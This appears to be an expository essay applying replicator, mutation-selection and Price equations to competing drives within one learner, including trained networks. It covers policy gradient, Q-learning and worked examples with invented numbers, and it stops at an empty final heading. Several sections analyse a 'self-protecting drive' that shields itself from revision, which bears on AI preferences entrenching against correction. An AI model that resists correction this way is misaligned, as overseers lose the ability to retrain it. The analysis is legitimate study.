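# Replicator and mutation-selection models of competing drives within a single agent

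## Treating one mind as a population of drives

Replicator and mutation-selection models are equations from evolutionary biology. They describe how the make-up of a population changes when some members multiply faster than others (selection) and some turn into another type (mutation). Biologists apply them to genes, viruses and bacteria. They can also describe a single learner, whether a person, an animal or a trained network, if we treat the learner's dispositions as the population.

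An apprentice cook might have a habit of tasting each dish before it leaves the kitchen and a tendency to hurry when orders pile up. The two conflict, and on a given evening one has more influence on what the cook does. Praise and burnt sauces strengthen some habits and weaken others. They also change the habits themselves, so that a cook who used to taste the sauce now just adds salt at the end. Someone who recorded every evening how much each habit contributed would have data much like a biologist's table of gene frequencies, and could ask, as the biologist does, which habits are gaining, whether one will take over, and whether any will last.

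### Where the idea came from

The logic of natural selection applies to more than organisms. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in that respect. Anything that meets these conditions may evolve. Inheritance can be genetic or cultural, and resources need not be scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. In a learner, dispositions would have to differ, be strengthened by learning to different degrees, and carry over from one occasion to the next. It is harder to establish whether the dispositions of a brain or a network meet these conditions.

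The psychologist B. F. Skinner applied the idea of selection to behaviour. *Selection by Consequences* (1981) treats natural selection, the shaping of individual behaviour and the evolution of cultures as examples of one kind of causation, which exists "only in living things, or in machines made by living things". In operant conditioning, the consequences of a response make it more or less likely to recur. Skinner (1984), in a later printing of the paper, called this "a second kind of selection by consequences". The remark about machines is an aside, but it could include trained networks.

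McDowell and Popa (2010), in a passage that Emory University reproduces, describe a computational version of Skinner's argument. A simulated organism holds a population of possible behaviours and emits one at random. If reinforcement follows, selection and reproduction build a new population, in which each behaviour has a certain chance of mutating by the flip of one random bit. The organism then emits another behaviour and the cycle repeats. Selection, which strengthens behaviours, is a separate step from mutation, which rewrites them at its own rate.

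In recent writing on AI forums, the units are larger than single responses. *Selection processes for subagents* lists pressures that might split a brain or a network into several modules, each with its own preferences. For instance, an animal facing a predator of unknown speed might do best to plan both how to fight and how to flee, then choose at the last moment. The post also cautions that nobody has settled whether human brains contain sub-agents, or whether the concept refers to anything real.

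*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the "cognitive pattern" as its unit, meaning any computation inside an AI that influences the AI's actions. One example is a circuit that makes a robot reach for trash when trash is near. If reaching earns reward, training strengthens the circuit. This explanation assumes much less than one that treats the circuit as a small agent, so the cognitive pattern is a safer starting point than the sub-agent.

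### The terms

A *drive* is a disposition inside one learner that influences its behaviour and can gain or lose influence. The cook's habit of tasting and the trash-grabbing circuit are both drives. A drive's *share* is its fraction of the total influence over the learner's behaviour. If tasting has a fifth of the influence over the cook's behaviour, its share is 0.2.

Shares are easier to define than to measure. *The behavioral selection model* suggests disabling a pattern and recording how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change, but offers this only as an illustration. Shares are also an idealisation, because influences measured this way need not add up. If two habits work only in combination, removing either one removes the whole effect, so summing their influences counts that effect twice.

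Learning happens in rounds. For the cook, a round is one evening's service, and for a network it is one update of the weights. In each round, learning multiplies a drive's influence by the drive's *growth factor*, the counterpart of fitness in biology. A habit with an influence of 20 units and a growth factor of 1.20 grows to 24. Learning also turns part of the drive into something else, as when tasting becomes automatic salting. This is called *revision*, the counterpart of mutation, and the *revision rate* is the fraction of a drive's influence lost to it in one round. At a rate of 0.25, the habit loses 6 of its 24 units and ends the round at 18, less than it started with, even though it earned praise all evening.

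*Retained growth* combines the two numbers. With *w* for the growth factor and *u* for the revision rate,

retained growth = *w* × (1 − *u*),

which for this habit is 1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90. Retained growth decides which drive gains on which. The biologists Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, use the same product, a genotype's fitness times the fraction of its offspring without mutations, and call it the replacement rate.

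Most revisions to a well-tuned habit produce something vaguer rather than another well-tuned habit. An example is a general fussiness about food that leads to no particular action. Together, these weak, unspecific dispositions form the *unorganised pool*.

A population reaches *fixation* when one drive makes up all of it, as in a cook who does nothing but hurry. Lewontin describes an example in the plant genus *Oenothera*, where pollen with one version of a gene outcompetes pollen with the other by 2.7 to 1. If nothing opposes it, this advantage cuts the frequency of the losing version tenfold in 2.3 generations, and the winning version spreads to the entire population, "barring an occasional mutant".

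That exception becomes important when mutants are common. In *mutation-selection balance*, selection restores what revision removes in each round, and the shares hold steady. The tasting habit loses a little of its share every evening to mere fussiness, and praise makes up the loss. Bull and colleagues illustrate the balance with two genotypes, of fitness 1.5 and 1.0, which lose 70 and 60 percent of their offspring to mutation, so their replacement rates are 0.45 and 0.40. A population that starts with only the fitter genotype settles at the same proportions as one that starts with almost none of it.

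As the fitter genotype's mutation rate rises, its steady share falls, eventually to zero. The *error threshold* is the revision rate above which selection can no longer keep the best drive in the population. A head chef who changed every method every night might push the apprentice past this threshold, because no habit would last unchanged long enough for praise to strengthen it.

### Two meanings of drift

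*Value drift* is change in an agent's drives over time, from any cause. A cook who cared most about flavour at twenty and about speed at thirty has undergone value drift, whether the cause was praise, revision or a new employer. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use the term more narrowly in *Value Drifts*, for shifts in the values a language model expresses during training. They put 550 questions on 11 topics to successive versions of a model, had another model classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing, and tracked the averages. As a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak within the first tenth of that training.

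Such a measurement detects value drift but does not identify its cause. Training could produce the same rise by strengthening a neutral disposition or by rewriting a partisan one.

*Sampling drift* is random change in shares that occurs because a learner draws only finitely many trials. The equivalent in biology is genetic drift. Suppose the cook has two equally good habits with a share of 0.5 each, and each habit's share the next evening is the fraction of this evening's dishes that happened to use it. With *N* dishes and a share *p*, the typical chance deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which is about 0.16 for ten dishes and 0.016 for a thousand. After a slow evening, one habit may well hold two thirds of the influence even though it is no better than the other.

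Sampling drift favours no particular drive, and it fades as trials accumulate. It is one possible cause of value drift, but value drift can also happen quickly and steadily in one direction, with almost no influence from chance.

### Three ways for a drive to last

A drive can last because it earns more reinforcement than others, because it blocks its own revision, or because it survives revision intact.

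The most familiar way for a circuit to last is by earning more reinforcement, which is central to Skinner's account. The trash-grabbing circuit lasts because grabbing trash is rewarded. Its growth factor is high, which may be enough to offset its losses to revision.

A *self-protecting drive* lowers its own revision rate. Someone who fears dogs crosses the street to avoid them, and so never meets the friendly dogs that would change the fear. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* summarises laboratory research in people showing that repeated harmless exposure to a feared cue reduces the fear, but less effectively when participants can avoid the cue. The evidence is mixed. Some rodent studies agree, but in the paper's own experiment a history of avoidance made no difference to how male rats unlearned their fear. Safety behaviours can also make patients more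 willing to go through exposure treatment, which would speed up revision.

Language models show a similar effect with no fear involved. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven copies of a model on survey answers that mixed Democratic and Republican majority opinions in different proportions, then tried to bring each copy back to an even balance. A second run of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, restored balance in all eleven when the mix was roughly even. When the training sequence included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, some copies did not reach balance with any mix.

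GRPO compares the rewards of several answers that the model itself produces. If nearly all of them agree, the rewards hardly differ and the model has little to learn from. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why GRPO exaggerates imbalances in the data less than other methods do. But it should also protect an entrenched preference, because a preference that dominates the model's answers leaves few alternatives to reward. On this evidence, the revision rate depends on both the drive and the learning method, and training by plain imitation may change a preference that GRPO barely affects.

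A *robust drive* is revised as often as others but keeps working after most revisions. The cook's rule of tasting before serving still works if the menu, kitchen or spoon changes. Avoidance can also be robust. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) taught people to avoid a threat and then extinguished the fear behind the avoidance. Low-cost avoidance persisted even after corrective experience had reached the fear, whereas the dog's fear lasts because no such experience reaches it. Biologists call a large-scale version of this robustness "survival of the flattest". Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) explain in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* that at high mutation rates, more robust populations can displace ones that replicate faster.

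The drive doesn't have to want anything in any of these cases. A fear of dogs, for example, has no wishes about its own future. Lewontin recalls Darwin's remark that a plant at the edge of a desert struggles for life against the drought, and "competition" among drives is a similar figure of speech. *The behavioral selection model* uses even the word "motivation" broadly enough to include a rule that a closing bracket should follow an opening one.

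*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, concedes that the original left out reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the dominant cause of an AI's motivations. A cook who thinks things over and resolves never to hurry again has changed a drive too suddenly for a constant rate to describe. Models with fixed rates are best suited to the slow, unreflective part of learning.

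### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a learner, such as a cook, has two drives and an unorganised pool. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such values in a real learner. Drive A is ordinary, like the habit of tasting. Drive P protects itself, like a habit of brushing off complaints. It brings the cook slightly less reward, but it also keeps away the criticism that would change it.

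| | Growth factor | Revision rate | Retained growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drive A | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.990 |
| Self-protecting drive P | 1.05 | 0.02 | 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029 |
| Unorganised pool | 1.00 | none | 1.000 |

Whatever revision removes from A or P goes into the pool and never returns. Bull and colleagues make the same assumption about mutants in their basic model, and find that a very small amount of back mutation changes the results little, while a large amount changes them a good deal. The assumption is debatable for habits, because a cook can relearn how to taste.

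In every round, learning increases A by 10 percent and P by 5 percent. Revision then removes 10 percent of A but only 2 percent of P, so P has the higher net growth. Can P spread from a tiny share to take over the learner, even though some of it goes into the pool in every round? And if revision speeds up for every drive, including P, can any drive last, or does the pool end up with everything?

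## The replicator equation and the learning rules that follow it

Whether the self-protecting drive P can take over the cook depends on its share of the total, which can shrink even while P grows. If P grows 5 percent in a round and everything else grows 10 percent, P's share falls. The replicator equation describes how shares change under selection alone, before revision. Some simple learning rules follow it on average. Policy gradient, a standard method in modern reinforcement learning, follows it only when modified, and the ordinary version favours whatever is already common.

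### From multiplication to shares

Suppose action *i* has a share *x*ᵢ of a learner's behaviour and a growth factor *w*ᵢ. Multiplying the two and dividing by the new total gives the share after one round,

*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / *W*,

where *W* is the average growth factor, with each action counting in proportion to its share. The change over the round is therefore

*x*ᵢ′ − *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *W*) / *W*.

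A share rises if its growth factor is above the average and falls if it is below.

The equation more often appears in continuous time. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, derive that version by letting each round last a short time δ and writing the growth factor as 1 + *f*ᵢδ, where *f*ᵢ is the action's growth rate, or value. The change in share becomes *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*)δ / (1 + *F*δ), with *F* for the average value. Dividing by δ and making the rounds ever shorter leaves

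d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*).

This is the replicator equation. Per unit of share, an action grows at its own value minus the population average.

Suppose the cook checks sauces by tasting, smelling or looking, and these methods have invented growth factors of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. Tasting is the best method but starts out rare.

| After round | Tasting | Smelling | Looking | Average growth factor |
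|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 1.050 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.343 | 0.514 | 1.089 |
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.378 | 0.425 | 1.131 |
| 3 | 0.261 | 0.401 | 0.338 | 1.177 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.259 | 1.222 |
| 5 | 0.408 | 0.401 | 0.190 | 1.265 |

Smelling gains share for four rounds and then starts to lose it, although its growth factor never changes. By then the average has passed 1.2. The ratio of tasting to smelling grows by the same factor in every round, 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, and tasting eventually approaches fixation. (The Price equation accounts for the rise in the average.)

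Values can also depend on the shares. In rock-paper-scissors, paper does well only while rock is common. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, simulated the replicator equation for this game, starting with rock at 0.40, paper at 0.35 and scissors at 0.25. The shares cycle indefinitely, and after fifty thousand small steps rock was at 0.419.

With values like these, the length of a round can matter a great deal. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three step-by-step models in games where a choice's payoff falls as more players make it. All three models turn into the replicator equation as the steps shrink. The biological model, in which types reproduce, settles down whatever the step size. A learning rule called exponential weights, which weights each action by the exponential of its total past payoff, almost inevitably becomes chaotic once the steps are large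 enough. If the rewards are constant, though, exponential weights multiplies each action's weight by a constant in every round, as in the table, and larger steps only speed it up.

### Cross's rule

We can apply the equation to a single learner by reading the shares as the probabilities with which it chooses each action. The list of these probabilities is the learner's *policy*. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, map the population to the agent, its types to actions, and fitness to reward.

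One of the simplest reinforcement rules, which Cross proposed in 1973, updates these probabilities directly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. When an action earns a reward *r*, its probability moves a fraction α*r* of the way towards 1, where α is the step size, and every other probability shrinks by the same fraction. Suppose the cook tastes with probability 0.1, smells with probability 0.3 and looks with probability 0.6. If tasting earns a reward of 0.5 and α is 0.1, the fraction is 0.05, and the new probabilities are 0.145, 0.285 and 0.570.

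A single step like this looks nothing like the replicator equation, but the average step does. With probability *x*ᵢ the learner chooses action *i*, which then gains α*r*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ). With probability *x*ⱼ it chooses some other action *j*, and action *i* loses α*r*ⱼ*x*ᵢ. Adding up all the cases gives

average change in *x*ᵢ = α*x*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*),

where *R* is the average reward under the current policy. This is the replicator equation with reward as the value.

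The average leaves out sampling drift, which is considerable when steps are large. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, gave conditions under which this drift disappears in the limit. As Garrido-Merchán states the theorem for Cross's rule, if α shrinks towards zero while the learner takes 1/α steps per unit of time, the random process converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite period. This happens because the 1/α random jumps, each of size around α, mostly cancel out and leave a total deviation of around √α, or about 0.03 when α is 0.001. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners at this step size in three simple games, and the learners' paths followed the replicator curves closely.

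The restriction to finite time matters because, at any fixed step size, a Cross learner can get stuck on an inferior action by luck. Each time the cook smells the sauce and earns a reward, the probability of doing anything else shrinks by the same fraction, so the run of smelling may never end. This cannot happen under the replicator equation, where tasting always gains on smelling. Bauer, Alonso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* that Cross learners also soon leave the circular paths that the replicator equation follows in rock-paper-scissors.

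Börgers and Sarin add that when their conditions fail, the limit still depends on the replicator process, but also on a second effect they call probability matching. The term usually means choosing each option in proportion to how often it is rewarded, rather than settling on the best one.

### Ordinary and natural policy gradient

Trained networks usually adjust scores rather than probabilities. In a *softmax policy*, each action has a score *y*ᵢ, and its probability is e^*y*ᵢ divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. Differentiating this formula gives

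d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(d*y*ᵢ/d*t* − average of d*y*ⱼ/d*t*).

The policy therefore obeys the replicator equation if each score rises at a rate equal to its action's reward.

Policy gradient instead moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward most steeply. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, work out what this does to the scores when every action's reward is known:

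d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*).

The right-hand side is the same as in Cross's rule. Cross's rule adds it to the probability, however, while policy gradient adds it to the score, and converting scores into probabilities multiplies by the share once more. The result is

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ[*x*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*) − Σⱼ *x*ⱼ²(*r*ⱼ − *R*)].

Each action's advantage is now weighted by that action's share, so the agent learns faster about common actions. To show the size of the effect, we give the cook's three methods rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, which average 0.05 at the starting shares.

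| | Share | Growth per unit of share, replicator | Growth per unit of share, ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasting | 0.1 | +0.450 | +0.081 |
| Smelling | 0.3 | +0.150 | +0.081 |
| Looking | 0.6 | −0.150 | −0.054 |

Tasting has three times smelling's advantage but is chosen a third as often, so under policy gradient it does not gain on smelling. If tasting started at 0.05 and smelling at 0.35, smelling would pull further ahead at first, even though it is the worse method. Under this rule an action's growth factor also depends on how often the action is already chosen, so rarity slows the growth of a new action.

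*Natural* policy gradient removes this handicap. The steepest direction depends on how one measures the length of a step. Ordinary gradient measures the change in the scores, while natural gradient uses Fisher information to measure the change in the probabilities. Raising a rare action's score by one point barely alters the policy, so natural gradient allows a larger change to that score. This cancels the extra factor *x*ᵢ, so each score rises at rate *r*ᵢ − *R* and the shares again follow the replicator equation. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (Harper and Safyan, 2020) describes the same relation in biological terms, with the replicator equation as the natural gradient of average fitness for certain fitness landscapes. Applying ordinary gradient directly to the probabilities, without scores, gives another rule, in which a share's change doesn't depend on its size.

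Hennes and colleagues show how much the extra factor can slow a learner. Their learner plays matching pennies, with an added third option that always loses, against an opponent who shows heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, ordinary policy gradient has made tails so rare that the score for tails climbs very slowly. The learner's regret, its shortfall against the best single action in hindsight, grows in proportion to the length of the game. Under exponential weights, which is equivalent to the discrete replicator equation, regret stays constant.

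They then changed policy gradient to skip the softmax when computing the gradient, which amounts to using a natural gradient at the output only. In three card games, with small neural networks and rewards that reversed sign partway through training, the modified rule converged faster than ordinary policy gradient.

The modification makes updates very noisy when the learner can try only one action at a time. To compensate for trying rare actions less often, the learner has to divide each reward by the probability of the action. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out in ordinary policy gradient but remains in the replicator version. An action with a probability of 0.01 then gets an update a hundred times larger when the learner tries it. The updates are right on average, but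 the noise brings back the sampling drift that small steps were supposed to remove.

The same mismatch arises in work on language models. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the replicator equation to explain how reward training concentrates a model on a few answers, but calls the equation an idealised simplification. It uses the equation partly because the solution is simple, with each share growing as e^(*rt*) before renormalising. Results that depend only on which answer comes to dominate may carry over to ordinary training, but estimates of how quickly a rare answer spreads probably won't.

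### Boltzmann Q-learning

All these rules eventually stop choosing inferior actions, but Boltzmann Q-learning keeps trying them. For each action the learner stores an estimate *Q*ᵢ of the reward, and after each trial it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward it received. It then chooses actions by a softmax of *Q*ᵢ/*T*, where *T* is a *temperature*. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate, and at a very high one it picks almost at random.

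Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive the equation for the shares. In continuous time each estimate changes at the rate α(*r*ᵢ − *Q*ᵢ). Putting this into the softmax formula gives a growth per unit of share of

(α/*T*)[(*r*ᵢ − *R*) − (*Q*ᵢ − average *Q*)].

The estimates can then be eliminated, because under a softmax *Q*ᵢ − *Q*ⱼ equals *T* ln(*x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ). With time in units of *T*/α, the result is

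d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ[*r*ᵢ − *R* + *T* Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*x*ⱼ/*x*ᵢ)].

The part with *r*ᵢ − *R* is the replicator equation. The temperature term raises the growth rates of rare actions and lowers those of common ones, regardless of reward. At the cook's starting shares and a temperature of 0.3, it adds 0.42 to the growth rate of tasting and 0.09 to that of smelling, and subtracts 0.12 from that of looking.

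Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017) explain in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* why researchers read this term as mutation. Acting alone, the term increases the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the learner spreads its choices. In a population, entropy corresponds to variety, which selection reduces and mutation replenishes. In a learner, the same term represents exploration.

The shares stop changing when every estimate equals the reward it is estimating. At that point the policy is a softmax of the rewards themselves:

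*x*ᵢ = e^(*r*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*r*ⱼ/*T*).

For the cook's rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, a temperature of 0.3 gives probabilities of 0.67 for tasting, 0.24 for smelling and 0.09 for looking. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the probability of tasting to 0.95, but looking still has a probability of 0.002. Kianercy and Galstyan note that this policy minimises a quantity like the free energy of physics, which is equivalent to maximising average reward plus *T* times entropy.

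Copying errors and the temperature term have different effects on drives or actions with small shares. In the example with drives A and P, revision removes the same fraction of a drive however small its share, and nothing returns from the pool, so a drive that started losing share would keep losing it. The temperature term contains −*T* ln *x*ᵢ, which grows without limit as an action's share approaches zero. Every hundredfold fall in that share adds another 4.6*T* to the action's growth rate. These increases eventually outweigh any deficit in reward, so no action dies out. But an action can survive at a tiny share without controlling behaviour, so this doesn't settle whether high temperatures produce something like an error threshold.

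The contrast applies only to errors that go in one direction. Bauer and colleagues add a different mutation term to Cross's rule, *M*(*c*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ), which draws each share towards a preset level *c*ᵢ at a rate *M*. Per unit of share, its inflow is *Mc*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ, which grows even faster than −*T* ln *x*ᵢ as the share falls. It can also bring back an action whose share is exactly zero, which the temperature term can't do because it is multiplied by the share.

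Language model training often subtracts from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) finds that natural gradient on this objective also gives replicator-like dynamics. The penalty depends on the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability under the reference model, so it pulls the model back towards the reference probabilities, whereas the temperature term pulls a learner towards choosing all options with equal probability.

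It is less certain how closely real Q-learning follows the equation. The derivation assumes that all the estimates change together, but ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a frequency-adjusted version that divides each update by the action's probability, and say that it matches the equation precisely. Garrido-Merchán likewise treats the match as a theorem for that version and an approximation for ordinary Q-learning. Bauer and colleagues object that the published arguments rest on unproved assumptions and ignore the randomness of the estimates, and they supply a proof for their own modified Cross rule instead. As evidence about brains, Kianercy and Galstyan cite experiments in which monkeys' choices in a competitive game were consistent with softmax learning. These results support the general form of the rule but do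 not test the equation for shares.

### What the equation leaves out

The replicator equation can't introduce new actions. An action with a share of zero stays at zero, however well it would have done. Even Bauer and colleagues' mutation term can bring back only actions that are already among the options. If automatic salting isn't one of the cook's options at the start, selection won't add it.

The equation also assumes that an action's value depends only on the current shares. Two cooks might taste their food equally often, one out of interest in the flavour and the other because the head chef is watching. When the head chef is away, they taste at different rates, which could not have been predicted from their earlier shares alone.

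In networks there is a further complication. Hennes and colleagues note that the replicator equation is limited to tabular settings, where each action in each situation has a separate score. In a network the same weights contribute to many scores at once. Under their modified rule, the scores in a given situation change at the rate

d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ(*r*ⱼ − *R*),

where *K*ᵢⱼ measures how far the scores of actions *i* and *j* depend on the same weights. If each score has its own weight, *K*ᵢⱼ is zero for different actions and the replicator equation holds. Otherwise an action can gain share because a related action earned the reward, just as a cook praised for tasting soup may start tasting sauces too.

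All these results concern the probabilities of actions, and treating those probabilities as the shares of drives is a further step, because different drives can produce the same policy. For example, a cook who tastes six dishes in ten might have a moderate habit of tasting, or a strong one that a tendency to hurry often overrides. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) comes closer to a model of drives, since its weights belong to whole policies that a single agent mixes together. The same mathematics applies to these weights. Natural gradient ascent on the scores behind them recovers the replicator equation, while ordinary gradient ascent only resembles it. However, the component policies in this model are given in advance.

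Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Models of Mechanisms*, argues that the biological and learning versions of the equation represent different mechanisms, because each depends on its own substantial idealisations. If so, a theorem about the equation holds for any learner that obeys it, but the biological explanation for the equation does not automatically apply to that learner. Under Cross's rule, for example, the learner adjusts a set of probabilities after each reward, and there are no parents or offspring.

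## Splitting change into selection and transmission with the Price equation

The replicator equation only describes how selection changes the shares of different drives, so it cannot model a round of learning that also changes the drives themselves. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, covers both kinds of change. It splits the change in the average of any measurable trait over one round into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else.

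*The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates the division with three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper takes only the best one, which raises the average from 0.5 to 0.9. But the shopper's rough handling lowers each apple's quality by 0.05, so the chosen apple ends up at 0.85. Selection adds 0.40 to the average and handling subtracts 0.05, for a net rise of 0.35.

### Deriving the equation

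Suppose drive *i* has a share of influence *x*ᵢ, a growth factor *w*ᵢ and a trait value *z*ᵢ, such as the minutes it takes up each evening. After the round, *x*ᵢ′ is the fraction of all influence that descends from drive *i*, and *z*ᵢ′ is the average trait value of those descendants. Mann stresses that descendants count towards their ancestor even if they no longer resemble it. If a tenth of the tasting habit turns into fussiness, that fussiness still counts among tasting's descendants and lowers their average.

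The average trait goes from Σ*x*ᵢ*z*ᵢ to Σ*x*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ′. Adding and subtracting Σ*x*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ splits the difference in two:

change in average = Σ(*x*ᵢ′ − *x*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ + Σ*x*ᵢ′(*z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ).

As before, growth gives *x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ/*W*, with *W* for the average growth factor. Substituting this, and writing Δ*z* for *z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ, produces the Price equation:

change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*W*.

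Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of growth factor and trait, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if faster-growing drives tend to have higher trait values. E is an average, and all these averages weight each drive by its share. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures transmission, meaning any change between a drive and its descendants, including revision.

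The equation also explains why the average growth factor rose across the cook's three ways of checking a sauce. If the trait is the growth factor and nothing is revised, the transmission term is zero and the covariance becomes the variance of *w*. At the starting shares the variance was 0.0405 and the average 1.05, so the average should rise by 0.0405/1.05, or 0.039, to the 1.089 in the table. It keeps rising as long as the surviving methods have different growth factors. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) uses the same split to derive Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a related result about genes.

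### The ordinary and the self-protecting drive

We can follow a drive's share by scoring that drive 1 and everything else 0, because the average score is then the share. Mann regards this coding as a workaround and derives a version of the equation for categories, which describes the whole distribution of types at once. With two drives and a pool, calculating each share separately is simple enough.

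Suppose the ordinary drive A and the self-protecting drive P each start with half the influence, and the unorganised pool is empty. Their growth factors of 1.10 and 1.05 average 1.075. The selection term for A is (0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1.075)/1.075, or +0.012. Revision takes a tenth of A's descendants, so the transmission term is −0.5 × 1.10 × 0.10/1.075, or −0.051.

| | Share before | Selection | Transmission | Share after |
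|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drive A | 0.500 | +0.012 | −0.051 | 0.460 |
| Self-protecting drive P | 0.500 | −0.012 | −0.010 | 0.479 |
| Unorganised pool | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.061 | 0.061 |

(Rounding puts some rows out by 0.001.)

Selection favours A, but A loses almost twice as much share as P. We can measure the effect of self-protection by giving P the same revision rate as A, 0.10, and changing nothing else. P's selection term stays at −0.012, but its transmission term falls from −0.010 to −0.049, and P ends the round at 0.440 instead of 0.479. So P's share of the total influence is about 0.039 higher with self-protection in this round, entirely because of transmission.

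The cook's average growth factor also falls slightly, from 1.075 to 1.070, even though learning has favored the better drive all evening. Selection raises the average by 0.0006, but revision lowers it by 0.0056 because the pool grows more slowly than either drive.

### Selection of behaviour within one animal

Psychologists simulated selection within an individual before they started using the Price equation. In *A Computational Model of Selection by Consequences*, McDowell (2004) modelled one organism's repertoire of behaviours. McDowell and Popa's model of an organism with mutating behaviours belongs to the same line of work.

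Researchers compare such organisms with animals by looking at how response rates depend on reward rates. A live animal responds more often as rewards become more frequent, but the increase levels off along a curve called Herrnstein's hyperbola. The simulated organisms follow a modern version of this curve, in which the reward rate has an exponent. Under strong selection, the exponent fell from nearly 1.0 at a mutation rate of 1 percent to 0.83 at rates of 10 percent and above. Experiments in which live animals choose between two sources of reward suggest an exponent of about 0.80, so the simulations match animals best when mutation is fairly common.

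Chi (2019), in *Monkey See Computer Do*, tested simulated organisms in a harder case, where the rewards for two options switched without warning among 33 pairs of schedules, and compared them with two rhesus monkeys in a similar environment. The simulated organisms' overall choice rates followed the generalised matching law, which relates the ratio of choices to the ratio of the rewards they bring. The law's parameters were comparable for the simulated organisms and the monkeys. This shows that selection with mutation can produce the coarse pattern of an animal's choices, but it is much weaker evidence that a monkey's brain contains a population of behaviours that reproduce.

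In 2017 the behaviour analyst William Baum applied the Price equation with behaviours as the units. One set of reinforcement trials serves as the parents and a later set as the offspring, and selection is the change in how the animal divides its time between behaviours. Borgstede and Eggert objected that this account does not explain how one behaviour produces another, so the fitness of a behaviour has no clear meaning.

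Their alternative, which Borgstede and Eggert (2021), in *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, call a multilevel model, takes whole animals as the units. An animal that survives counts as its own offspring. In the Price equation for the population, learning then belongs to the transmission term, since it changes an animal between one count and the next. Borgstede and Eggert apply the equation a second time inside that term, to the separate episodes in one animal's life. The fitness of a single episode means little, so they replace it with something that predicts fitness, such as food. The result is their covariance-based law of effect:

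*w*Δ*b* = β Cov(*p*, *b*) + δ.

Here *b* is the time the animal spends on an activity in each episode, Δ*b* is the change in the average of *b*, and *p* is the amount of food or another reinforcer. The slope β measures how strongly that reinforcer predicts evolutionary fitness across the population, *w* is the animal's own fitness, and δ is all change not caused by selection.

Suppose the cook tastes for 10, 20 and 30 minutes on three evenings and earns 2, 4 and 6 compliments. The covariance is 13.3, and the law predicts more tasting. If the cook had tasted for exactly 20 minutes every evening, the covariance would be zero and selection would change nothing, however many compliments arrived. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* (2021) makes this dependence on variation explicit by rewriting the selection part as the marginal value of the behaviour times its variance. In its example, an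 animal divides its time between two food patches with diminishing returns. The animal stops adjusting when small shifts in either direction no longer bring more food, which is also the division of time that the matching law predicts.

Borgstede and Anselme later proposed a method for estimating the selection part from an individual's data. Because β describes a population, not a single animal, the estimates assumed an imaginary population of identical animals, which is consistent but hard to interpret. An extension of the model instead sorts real individuals into classes and weights each class by its expected contribution to future generations.

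A more serious gap for self-protecting drives is that the law of effect does not model δ, which includes revision. Two habits with the same covariance between behaviour and reward could therefore last for very different lengths of time.

### From covariance to gradient descent

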